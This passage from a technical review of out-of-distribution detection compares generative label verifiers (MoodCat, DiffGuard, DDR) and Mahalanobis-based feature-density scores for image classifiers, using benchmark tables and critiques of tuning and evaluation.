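Conditioning on the label ranks the novel points correctly and makes wrong labels stand out even more. This is the best case for a class-conditional verifier, and it shows that the failures of unlabelled models need not carry over to p(x|y). But the halfway points closely resemble the blends that Fetaya and colleagues' class-conditional Glow failed to detect, so a label does not guarantee success in practice.

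The advantage disappears if both sheets belong to the same class, such as two breeds of dog, because the label then does not identify the sheet. A label would also help little with house numbers if they score well mainly because smooth, low-contrast images are easy to denoise under any label.

### Scores other than likelihood

Recent detectors built on diffusion models measure properties besides likelihood and denoising error. EigenScore measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. At noise level σ, the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t is

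Cov[x | x_t] = σ² ∇D(x_t)

where ∇D is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to its input. If small changes to the noisy image alter the output a lot, many different clean images are plausible. EigenScore adds up the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which measure the uncertainty in its main directions. In the two-sheet example, uncertainty is greatest halfway between the sheets, so the score is high for novel points even when the denoising error is low.

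GEPC, another 2026 method, measures equivariance consistency, or how well a transformation of the input carries over to the model's output. DUO combines the denoising error with a sensitivity score similar to EigenScore's. It takes that score from an intermediate layer of the network because later layers can weaken the signal. Javid and colleagues choose the layer that best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies of them, which requires no unfamiliar data.

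The table gives AUROC in percent from their comparison. The first column is the average over 12 dataset pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces. The other column headings list the familiar dataset first.

| Method | Average | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 58.4 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 48.0 |
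| GEPC | 78.4 | 75.0 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| EigenScore | 83.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 64.2 |
| DUO | 89.7 | 98.6 | 87.6 | 65.7 |

A diffusion model thus contains much more information about novelty than its likelihood captures. The 87.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is especially notable because the two datasets are so similar. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, however, DUO reaches only 65.7% against CIFAR-10 and 54.4%, close to chance, against faces. Each test used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images.

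Some of these results also depend on tuning. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 86.9% for EigenScore, compared with 83.8% in Javid and colleagues' table. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 against faces, where Shoushtari and colleagues report 70.0% and Javid and colleagues report 42.7%. The original method uses a validation set to choose the number of noise levels and how to combine the repeated noise draws at each level. With fixed settings, Shoushtari and colleagues got 44.8% for that pair.

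EigenScore, GEPC and DUO work without labels, so they would give a photograph of a cat the same score whether the classifier called it a cat or a truck. They can check whether an input is novel but not whether its predicted label is correct.

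## Benchmark evidence: regenerating the input from its predicted label

A verifier can also check a label without computing a density, by regenerating the input as a member of the predicted class and comparing the result with the original. If a classifier labels a cat as a truck, the generator should replace parts of the cat with parts of a truck, so the two pictures will not match. This method, called generate-and-compare, has four steps.

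1. The classifier assigns the input x a label ŷ.
2. The generator produces a new version, x̂ = G(x, ŷ).
3. A comparison measure d(x, x̂) scores the difference.
4. The verifier accepts the label if the difference is below a threshold.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) groups such methods with reconstruction-based detectors, many of which regenerate the input without any label and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. These label-free detectors rely on the model failing to reproduce novel inputs, but Javid and colleagues found that diffusion models can reproduce them as well as familiar ones. Supplying the predicted label can make the generator change a novel input that it could otherwise have copied.

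### What the generator should copy

A useful generator keeps the input's features that vary within a category, such as angle, colour and background, and takes the category itself from the label. If it copies too much of the input, a cat labelled "truck" comes back as the same cat, and the difference between the input and the new image is small whether the label is right or wrong. If it copies too little, it generates a different truck, and even a correctly labelled truck looks very different from its new version.

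We can calculate the trade-off exactly in the Gaussian example with 3,072 irrelevant numbers. Suppose the generator always sets the informative number x to the average of the predicted class, −2 for A or 2 for B, and the verifier measures squared distance. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong labels and for detecting novel inputs with x = 8 and label B. The first row is for a generator that ignores the label.

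| Generator | Wrong labels | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every number, including x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copies only the irrelevant numbers | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Draws new irrelevant numbers | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The generator in the middle row does far better than the exact density p(x|ŷ), which reached only 0.56 and 0.62, because the numbers the generator copies cancel when the input is compared with its regenerated version. This comparison also keeps the evidence of novelty that the log-ratio between two labels loses, since x = 8 is still six units from the centre of class B.

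This advantage depends on the generator distinguishing irrelevant features from relevant ones. Because the generator copies the irrelevant features, the comparison cannot detect anything unusual in them. If one of the 3,072 irrelevant numbers were changed to 8, the verifier would accept the input.

### Searching each class's generator

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, trained a separate generator for each of the ten digits in MNIST. To classify an image x, they look for the closest image that each generator Gₖ can produce:

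zₖ* = argmin ‖x − Gₖ(z)‖, taken over all codes z

The search tries random codes and then refines the best one by numerical optimisation. The predicted class is the one whose generator comes closest to the input, and the remaining distance is the confidence score. The codes contain 15 numbers for the GANs and 10 for the variational autoencoders, which are enough to match a digit's slant but presumably too few to copy an arbitrary 784-pixel image.

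Wang and colleagues trained only on digits. For the test, they added 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets, to the MNIST test digits. They first removed characters that a person might read as digits. About three quarters of the test images therefore had no correct label.

They plotted risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of images that the system labels rather than rejects. Risk is the error rate among the labeled images, and any label for an Omniglot character counts as an error. If the confidence score is reliable, a strict enough threshold should reduce the risk to zero.

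An ordinary convolutional network gave 5,644 images a softmax probability of 1, to within the computer's precision, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters. No threshold can separate images with the same probability, so the network's risk could not fall below 6.1%. The generators' risk fell to zero, although they classified digits less accurately than the network. Their accuracy on MNIST was 97.81% with GANs and 98.35% with autoencoders, compared with 96.91% for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image.

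The network accepts only 343 characters, about 1% of the Omniglot images, while the same threshold accepts 5,301 digits, or 53% of the MNIST test set. Softmax therefore ranks most of the characters below most of the digits. The logits might have separated the tied characters and digits, but Wang and colleagues used only the softmax output. Their risk plots also omit the nearest-neighbour classifier, so it is unclear how much the generators improve on the distance to the nearest training image.

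The best-performing system was a hybrid that used the generators' distance to decide which images to label and the network to choose the labels. Its risk was no higher than the network's at any coverage. However, the hybrid uses the distance to the closest generator of any class, so it only checks that the image resembles some digit, which may not be the one the network chose. A verifier would use only the generator for the network's label.

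Some generators could reproduce inputs from outside their class. The generator for 8, for example, produced a passable 5, and several newer types of GAN had the same problem. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing pixel distance with a learned measure of similarity, but they warn that the search could then find images that score as similar but look nothing like the input.

### MoodCat: masking the image and filling it in

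Wang and colleagues doubted that any generative model of the time could capture photographs like those in ImageNet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu, 2022) introduces MoodCat, which extends the idea to small colour photographs and replaces the search with a single pass through one generator. Yang and colleagues call it the first work on unfamiliar inputs to consider semantics explicitly, though Lis, Nakka and colleagues had already regenerated whole scenes from maps of predicted labels (*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, 2019).

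The system first hides a random 10% to 30% of the image. An encoder compresses the rest into 128 numbers, and a decoder turns them into a complete image of the predicted class. The label sets the scale and offset of the signals at each stage of the decoder, so it influences the whole picture. Training uses the true labels and rewards the generator for matching the original image and for fooling a discriminator, which scores each pixel as well as the whole image.

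MoodCat masks part of the input so that the decoder has to use the label, whereas the Deep Verifier Network penalises label information in its code.

A third network, the scorer C, compares the original with the regenerated image. To train it without outliers, Yang, Gao and Xu regenerate each familiar image x twice, once under its correct label y and once under a random wrong label y′. The scorer learns to give the correct version a score of at least 1 and the wrong version a score of at most −1, by minimising

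L = max(0, 1 − C(x, x̂_y, y)) + max(0, 1 + C(x, x̂_y′, y′))

The full system adds two standard perceptual measures, LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images by their features in a pretrained network. It rejects the input if any of the three scores exceeds its limit.

The tests use a benchmark in which an image counts as unfamiliar only if its content falls outside the training categories. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with no outliers in training.

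| Unfamiliar images | ODIN | Energy | MoodCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 83.3 | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 89.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.7 | 81.7 | 90.6 |
| Textures | 84.1 | 80.7 | 94.2 |
| LSUN scenes | 84.6 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| Places365 scenes | 82.0 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Average | 82.0 | 83.8 | 91.4 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is the most informative because that dataset is the most like CIFAR-10. A related test divided CIFAR-10 itself into six known and four unknown categories. MoodCat reached 89.5%, compared with 83.5% for the best competing method, which models codes with a class-conditional autoencoder. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, MoodCat averaged 87.5%, compared with 79.3% for the energy method, according to the paper's appendix.

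The size of MoodCat's lead depends on how well the baselines perform. A year later, two of the same researchers tested the energy score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with another ResNet18 and reported 86.2% instead of 79.7%. MoodCat's lead over that figure would be less than four points, down from ten.

Yang, Gao and Xu also tested a version trained with unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet. It regenerates each image under a label other than the classifier's guess and treats the result as another mismatch. The average on CIFAR-10 rises to 94.3%, slightly above the 93.8% of UDG, the best competing method trained with the same extra images. On CIFAR-100, the lead is much larger, 89.3% to 79.6%.

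### What makes MoodCat work

Removing the label from the generator lowers the AUROC from 89.6% to 63.6% when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data and CIFAR-100 is the unfamiliar. With the two datasets swapped, it falls from 87.8% to 52.5%, which is nearly chance. Che and colleagues ran no comparable test on the Deep Verifier Network, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a verifier can get its information from the label.

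The mask contributes little. A version trained and tested without masking scored 90.8%, compared with 91.8% for the standard version. Perhaps the 128-number code already limits how much the generator can copy.

Most of the performance comes from the trained scorer. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the scorer alone reaches 89.1%, while LPIPS and DISTS reach 73.9% and 72.1% on their own. The perceptual measures help more when the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones. On textures, for example, the scorer alone reaches 87.5% and the full system 94.2%.

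The scorer receives the original image, the label and the regenerated image, so it could learn to judge whether the original fits the label and ignore the regenerated version. In that case MoodCat would be an ordinary second classifier trained to detect mismatched labels. The weak results of LPIPS and DISTS, which compare only the two images, are consistent with this. So is the success of *Learning to Verify*, which checks labels with a second classifier and no generator. Giving the scorer only the original image and label would show whether it needs the regenerated image, but Yang, Gao and Xu do not report that experiment.

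In one typical failure, a photograph of cattle labelled "horse" passes because the legs and tail fit a horse. In others, an ostrich with its head down fails because the pose is rare, and some ordinary images fail because the mask happens to cover the object.

In its basic form, with only the trained scorer, MoodCat needs about three quarters as much computation per image as a ResNet18. A developer with enough computing power to run the classifier can therefore usually run the verifier too.

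### DiffGuard: guiding a pretrained diffusion model

GANs conditioned on both an image and a label are hard to train on large photographs because the two conditions can conflict. *DIFFGUARD* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using pre-trained diffusion models. It applies a deterministic procedure, DDIM inversion, to turn the image into noise from which the model can recover nearly the same image. It then generates an image from that noise while steering the model towards the predicted label.

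If the diffusion model accepts labels, the steering combines its noise prediction for the label, ε(xₜ, y), with its prediction for no label, ε(xₜ, ∅):

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + ω [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

The guidance scale ω controls the balance between copying the input and changing it to match the label. At ω = 0 the label has no effect and the model reconstructs the image. A small ω leaves novel images almost unchanged, while a large one distorts familiar images as well. To limit the distortion, Gao and colleagues apply the label only to the regions that most influenced the classifier's decision. They find these regions with a class activation map, which scores each part of the image by its contribution to the label.

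DiffGuard's ImageNet experiments also used a diffusion model trained without labels. The classifier under test steers this model through its gradient, which shows how to change the image to make the label more probable. A classifier trained on clean images gives poor gradients on noisy ones, so DiffGuard applies it to the model's current estimate of the clean image and cuts random patches out of that estimate. Together, these two techniques raised the average AUROC from 55.6% to 76.6%.

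This version stops the inversion early, once the image has lost a set amount of quality. Familiar images lose quality faster than novel ones, so they go through fewer steps and their reconstructions are closer to the original. This difference in quality loss helps detection, but it depends on the image, not the label, so part of DiffGuard's performance may come from the input term.

On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues compare the two images by adding up the absolute differences between their classifier logits. On ImageNet they use DISTS, which tolerates changes in brightness that would greatly increase the pixel distance. *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* explains that DISTS and similar measures rely on networks pretrained on ImageNet and may not suit tiny images.

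### DiffGuard's results

On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, DiffGuard's average AUROC was 90.9%. An ensemble of classifiers reached 90.6%, and a score based on distance to the nearest training features reached 90.5%. DiffNB, which uses the same diffusion model and also compares logits but relies on denoising, reached 90.8%, so guiding the regeneration towards the predicted label added only 0.1 points with a real classifier. DiffGuard and MoodCat both scored 89.9% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, although the two papers prepared their tests differently.

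ImageNet was harder. Across four sets of unfamiliar photographs, DiffGuard averaged 76.6% with the unlabelled diffusion model and 71.0% with a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images and takes the label as input. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 80.8%. Gao and colleagues write that DiffGuard beats every baseline on Species, one of the four sets, but their table shows 73.2% for DiffGuard and 76.4% for the nearest-neighbour score.

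DiffGuard was more useful when combined with other scores. The combined system uses the baseline's decision when the baseline is confident and DiffGuard's otherwise. Adding DiffGuard to the nearest-neighbour score raised the average from 80.8% to 82.9%. The largest gains were on ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that a ResNet-50 labels with high confidence. On that dataset, adding DiffGuard to the maximum logit raised the result from 40.9% to 65.7%.

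Gao and colleagues did not train or fine-tune anything on outliers. But in their ablations, they chose the number of diffusion steps and the size of the guided region by average AUROC, apparently on the same unfamiliar datasets as the main test. Some settings matter a lot. In one ablation of early stopping, a small change in the permitted loss of quality raised the average AUROC from 60.0% to 66.2%.

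DiffGuard also states that all its diffusion models were trained only on familiar data. A later notice on its code page corrects this for the latent model, whose pretraining included OpenImages. One of the four unfamiliar test sets, OpenImage-O, comes from that collection. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because a model trained on such images may reproduce them more faithfully, making them harder to detect.

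Speed is a serious limitation. On one graphics processor, DiffGuard took about 20 seconds per image with the unlabelled model and two seconds with the latent one. At the slower speed, processing the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take nearly 12 days.

### When the classifier mislabels a familiar image

If a classifier calls a familiar cat a dog, the generator should make the image more like a dog, and the verifier should reject the prediction, as a user would want. Benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs, however, count this rejection as a false alarm because the image comes from the familiar distribution. This lowers the AUROC of a verifier that responds strongly to wrong labels. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their risk plots by counting every wrong label as an error, whatever its cause.

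Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a hypothetical oracle classifier, which gives every familiar image its true label and every unfamiliar image a random one. The table gives average results in percent, with the false positive rate (FPR) measured at a 95% true positive rate (TPR).

| Familiar data and diffusion model | AUROC, real classifier | AUROC, oracle | FPR, real classifier | FPR, oracle |
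|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 98.4 | 49.1 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, unlabelled model | 76.6 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet, latent model | 71.0 | 96.6 | 84.1 | 18.7 |

The unlabelled model probably gains less on ImageNet because the real classifier's gradients still steer it, whereas the latent model receives the oracle's label directly.

These results show that regeneration can be very sensitive to the label. Gao and colleagues conclude that detection should improve as classifiers become more accurate, but the oracle also changes the labels of unfamiliar images. A real classifier tends to give a novel object the most similar label it has, such as "horse" for cattle. A random label would more often be one like "truck", which is much easier to reject.

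The random labels must account for some of the gain. AUROC is an average over familiar images, so correcting the labels of 5% of them can raise it by at most 5 points. MoodCat's ResNet18 mislabels about 5% of CIFAR-10 images. If DiffGuard's does too, at least 2.5 of the 7.5 points come from the random labels. On ImageNet, the classifier is 76.1% accurate, so correct labels could add at most 23.9 points, but the latent model gains 25.6. The random labels could contribute much more, because correct labels reach these limits only if every mislabelled familiar image scored worse than every unfamiliar one before the correction and better than every one after it. A more accurate classifier would not label novel objects at random, so improving accuracy alone is unlikely to match the oracle's results.

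As with the Deep Verifier Network on CIFAR-100, the classifier's error rate limits the share of its mistakes that a verifier can catch. On ImageNet, accepting 95% of familiar images means accepting at least 79% of the mislabelled ones. Neither the MoodCat paper nor the DiffGuard paper reports how well its system separates correct from incorrect labels on familiar images, even though separating them is half of a verifier's purpose.

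### Comparing images in the classifier's features

*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that DiffGuard uses the wrong comparison measure on ImageNet. A familiar photograph with unusual details can look different after regeneration, while a novel object with familiar textures may barely change. The paper's system, DDR, also regenerates the image under the predicted label but compares the two versions inside the classifier.

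DDR uses two measures. For the features h in the classifier's last hidden layer, it computes a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which familiar features vary little:

d(x, x̂) = √[(h_x − h_x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h_x − h_x̂)]

where Σ is the covariance of the training features. For the logits, it divides the negative energy of the original by that of the regenerated image. A ratio below 1 means that the original fits the known classes less well than its new version does. The final score is a weighted sum of the ratio and 1/d.

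Fang and colleagues use a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. They avoid latent diffusion models because the compression networks in those models were trained on broader data. The table gives average AUROC in percent for a ResNet50. The first column covers the four datasets in DiffGuard's test, and the others cover separate near and far groups. DDPM-OOD and LMD regenerate images without using a label.

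| Method | Four datasets | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.3 | 76.0 | 84.6 |
| Energy | 73.4 | 75.9 | 88.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 84.3 | 72.1 | 93.3 |
| DDPM-OOD | 49.3 | 50.7 | 45.4 |
| LMD | 54.5 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| DiffGuard | 76.6 | 70.7 | 84.5 |
| DDR | 84.7 | 78.6 | 95.8 |

In this later test, the maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, beats DiffGuard on the near group and ties with it on the far group. DiffGuard leads on the original four datasets only because of ImageNet-O, where softmax scores 28.6%. On the other three, softmax averages 82.8% and DiffGuard 80.4%.

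DDR does much better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from regeneration. The energy ratio alone scores 71.8%, slightly below the plain energy score of the original image, so dividing by the regenerated image's energy does not help. The feature distance alone scores 80.8%, below the 84.3% of Mahalanobis++, a detector that measures distances in the classifier's features without generating anything.

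One step of DDR may also introduce a classifier-only signal. Before the comparison, Fang and colleagues project the regenerated image's features, but not the original's, onto the main directions in which training features vary. The difference h_x − h_x̂ therefore includes the part of the original's features that lies outside those directions. This part does not depend on the regenerated image, and other detectors already use it as a sign of novelty. Projecting only the regenerated image's features raises DDR's AUROC from 80.5% to 84.7%, but projecting both sets of features, which removes the extra part, lowers it to 79.9%. Fang and colleagues instead credit the gain to a cleaner reference image.

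Replacing the label-conditioned diffusion model with an unconditional one gave worse results. This supports using the label, although the two models may also differ in image quality.

### Regeneration from a printer's identity

*Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a narrow task in which the incidental content is known exactly. The task is to check copy detection patterns, which are dense black-and-white patterns that manufacturers print on packaging to expose counterfeits. A counterfeiter can scan and reprint a pattern so well that it looks the same, but the reprint carries slightly different traces of the printing process.

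The classes are two authentic printers, and the verifier has the original digital template for each print. It hides alternate squares of the template and uses a diffusion model to fill them in, given the print and the name of the printer. It then repeats the process with the other squares hidden. Only the hidden squares count towards the error, so the model cannot reduce it by copying the visible ones. Atoki and colleagues trained the model and set the threshold using only authentic prints.

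The diffusion model is itself the classifier. It picks the printer name that gives the lowest noise-prediction error, and it is right for 91% of authentic prints. Counterfeits usually get the name of the printer that made the authentic print they were copied from. The label therefore fits these novel inputs fairly well, which makes this a difficult case.

The system reached an AUROC of 97.5%, against 96.2% for the best baseline, which also uses a generative model. At a fixed threshold, its average error rate was 5.5%, about half the baseline's 10.6%. Using the full template instead of hiding squares lowered the AUROC only to 96.8%, so masking again made little difference. The reported ablations do not include a model without the printer's name, so it is unclear whether the label helped or the authentic prints alone were enough.

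## Density models of the classifier's internal features

Density models of pixels use most of their capacity to model detail unrelated to the label y. A trained classifier discards much of this detail. Its last hidden layer outputs a list of features, z = f(x), for the image x, and the network computes its logits from them. A ResNet-18 has 512 of these features, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. A developer can therefore model p(z|y) instead of p(x|y).

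Modelling a classifier's features instead of the images themselves can correct a ranking that scores unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the training data. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) tested both approaches with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. A PixelCNN trained on the images had an AUROC of 19.7%, while a much simpler model of a DenseNet's features reached 99.4%.

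### One Gaussian per class

The Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues assumes that the features of each class c follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share:

log p(z|c) = −½ d²(z, μ_c) + constant, where d²(z, μ_c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. Because all classes share Σ, the constant is the same for each class, and a smaller distance always means a higher density. Fitting the model requires computing the mean of each class's training features, then the covariance of all the features after subtracting their class means. The classifier needs no retraining. A separate covariance matrix for each class would be hard to estimate, since a matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries and CIFAR-100 has only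 500 training images per class.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by their connection to softmax. If we expand the square, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for all classes and cancels in Bayes' rule. With equally likely classes, the probabilities p(c|z) are then the softmax of

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ z − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

This is linear in z, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But many other distributions lead to the same softmax, because training doesn't directly constrain the term that cancelled, and the density depends on that term. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was as accurate as the original softmax. This shows that the classes are well separated, but comparing distances between classes cancels the same term, so it doesn't show that the Gaussian density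 is correct.

A two-dimensional example shows how the distance behaves. Class A has its mean at (−2, 0) and class B at (2, 0), both with standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. About 95% of a class's members lie within a squared distance of 5.99 from its mean. The classifier labeled every input in the table as B.

| Features | Logit for B implied by the Gaussians | d² to nearest mean | d² to B's mean |
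|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| (8, 0) | 14 | 36 | 36 |
| (−2, 0), a mislabelled A | −6 | 0 | 16 |

The points (4, 0) and (2, 2) are both two units from B's mean, but only the second is far outside the class, because B varies less vertically than horizontally. The point (8, 0) has the highest logit and the lowest density. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar picture to argue against treating logits as likelihoods.

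The last row shows the difference between two easily confused scores. Lee and colleagues use the distance to the nearest mean, regardless of the label the classifier chose, so their score accepts the mislabelled A. A verifier in the sense of Che and colleagues would use the distance to the predicted class and reject it. With ten classes, the log density under the best-fitting class exceeds log p(z) by at most 2.3 nats, so the nearest-class score is close to a density without labels and tests for novelty rather than a wrong label.

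Switching to the predicted class helps less than the table suggests, because the classifier computed its label from the same features. The case in the last row can occur only if the classifier's final layer disagrees strongly with the Gaussians. In the one-dimensional example from the theory section, the classifier labels an input B when x is above 0, so the members of A that it misclassifies all have x above 0. They tend to be farther from B's centre than real members of B, but a threshold that accepts 95% of class B also accepts about 91% of these mistakes.

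### The original results depended on tuning

Two additions improve the basic score. The first changes the input slightly to reduce the distance, much as ODIN changes it to raise softmax confidence. The second computes the score at several layers, choosing the nearest class separately at each, and takes a weighted sum. The table shows how much each addition helped for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

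| Score | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| With the nudge | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| With several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| With both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The Gaussian density alone beats softmax but performs well below ODIN. Both additions have settings to tune, and Lee and colleagues chose them using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. They set the layer weights with a logistic regression trained to separate the two groups, so the full system is partly a supervised detector of the outliers it is tested on.

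When the method was tuned on adversarial images instead of real outliers, the share of LSUN scenes it rejected fell from 90.9% to 56.6% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 but stayed at 91.4% for a DenseNet. The method can therefore work without real outliers, but a developer who has none cannot tell in advance whether it will.

Early layers often gave better scores than the last layer on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. This would be expected if those images had the resizing artefacts that later led Zhang and colleagues to exclude them, because early layers respond to fine texture.

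### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In Zhang and colleagues' larger benchmark, the plain Mahalanobis score did worse than the maximum softmax probability in all eight comparisons. The table gives AUROC in percent for near and far unfamiliar data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Softmax, near / far | Mahalanobis, near / far | Relative Mahalanobis, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
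| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 84.2 / 89.7 | 89.8 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 80.2 / 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 82.6 / 88.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 55.4 / 74.3 | 77.0 / 86.4 |

The last column is a correction by Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, the eigenvectors of Σ:

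d² = Σᵢ lᵢ²/λᵢ

where lᵢ is the displacement from the class mean in direction i and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. Dividing by the variance means that every direction contributes about 1 on average for a familiar image, whether or not it carries useful information. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two. The rest added noise, much like the 3,072 irrelevant numbers in the earlier Gaussian example.

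Their remedy follows the background model that had worked on bacterial DNA. They fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training features regardless of class, and subtract the distance under it:

relative distance to class c = d²(z, μ_c) − d₀²(z, μ₀)

The two distances are nearly equal in directions where the class means coincide, so subtracting one from the other cancels them there. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1% on that pair and from 53.1% to 69.0% on the DNA data.

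The subtraction also removes any novelty that appears only in those directions. In the two-dimensional example, the background Gaussian has variances of 5 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The point (8, 0) still has a high relative score of 23.2. But (2, 2), which is four standard deviations from B's mean, scores −0.8, the same as the mean itself.

The later benchmark *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, fits this trade-off. The relative score was slightly better than the plain one on near novelty (83.0% against 82.3%) but worse on far novelty (84.6% against 87.8%). The correction also does little for some networks pre-trained on large collections and fine-tuned on the familiar data. For a vision transformer fine-tuned this way on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues report 93.1% with the relative score and 94.4% with the plain distance. They suspect that fine-tuning had already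 removed most of the uninformative features.

### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the feature vector

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested whether features are Gaussian. If they were, the lengths of the feature vectors within a class would cluster tightly around √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²). But in a SwinV2 transformer trained on ImageNet, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, with a heavy-tailed distribution. Images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not. The method often accepted plain black or single-colour images because they activate the network weakly and therefore produce short vectors.

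Their fix is to divide every feature vector by its length, in training and testing, before computing the means, covariance and distances. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five unfamiliar datasets, this lowered the average false positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. The improvement was largest where the Gaussian assumption had been least accurate. On NINCO, a dataset of novel objects from which its creators had removed familiar ones, the SwinV2 model's rate dropped from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalisation also reduced the number of simple synthetic-image tests this model failed from 10 of 17 to none.

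Three of the 44 classifiers did not improve. Two were transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved, and the other was a ResNet-50. Yet *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that the ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD benchmark improved from 55.4% to 74.7% AUROC on near novelty. The two ResNet-50s differ in accuracy, so the training recipe probably determines how much normalisation helps. Even 74.7% is slightly below the 76.0% that Zhang and colleagues report for softmax.

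### A mixture without labels

Shao and colleagues drop the class labels altogether. They fit a mixture of up to 1,000 Gaussians to the features of the training images and flag any input whose features have low density:

p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here each component has a weight πₖ and a diagonal covariance, and need not correspond to a class. The main tests use two CIFAR-100 classifiers, a DenseNet with 72.8% accuracy and a Wide ResNet with 80.2%. "Calibrated softmax" in the table divides the logits by a temperature chosen to make confidence match accuracy. The table's figures are AUROC in percent.

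| Classifier / unfamiliar data | Mixture | Mahalanobis | Calibrated softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet / house numbers | 95.7 | 94.4 | 80.6 |
| DenseNet / Tiny ImageNet | 96.8 | 95.3 | 74.0 |
| Wide ResNet / house numbers | 81.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| Wide ResNet / Tiny ImageNet | 85.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |

A density fitted without class labels thus matched or beat one Gaussian per class, which suggests that the Mahalanobis method's success on novel inputs depends little on the labels. The more accurate classifier was also the worse novelty detector, possibly because it discarded more information, although the two networks differ in other ways.

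The same mixture detected adversarial images from two standard attacks that targeted only the classifier. Its AUROCs ranged from 76% to 100%, similar to those of the Mahalanobis method.

Shao and colleagues are among the few who also test ordinary mistakes. Features of misclassified test images had lower density on average than those of correctly classified ones (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³). The mixture detected mistakes better than a variational autoencoder and a flow trained on the same features, but it only matched calibrated softmax on the Wide ResNet and did worse than softmax on the DenseNet. In a further experiment, they moved each image's features towards higher density before classifying them. This corrected some mistakes and caused others, for a net gain in accuracy of at most about 0.6 points.

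### A diffusion model of ResNet-18 features

A Gaussian is a crude model of the features, and a better model might detect more unfamiliar inputs. Järve and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model on the features of the ResNet-18 classifiers in OpenOOD and computing three scores. They also proved that density is the optimal score when unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed.

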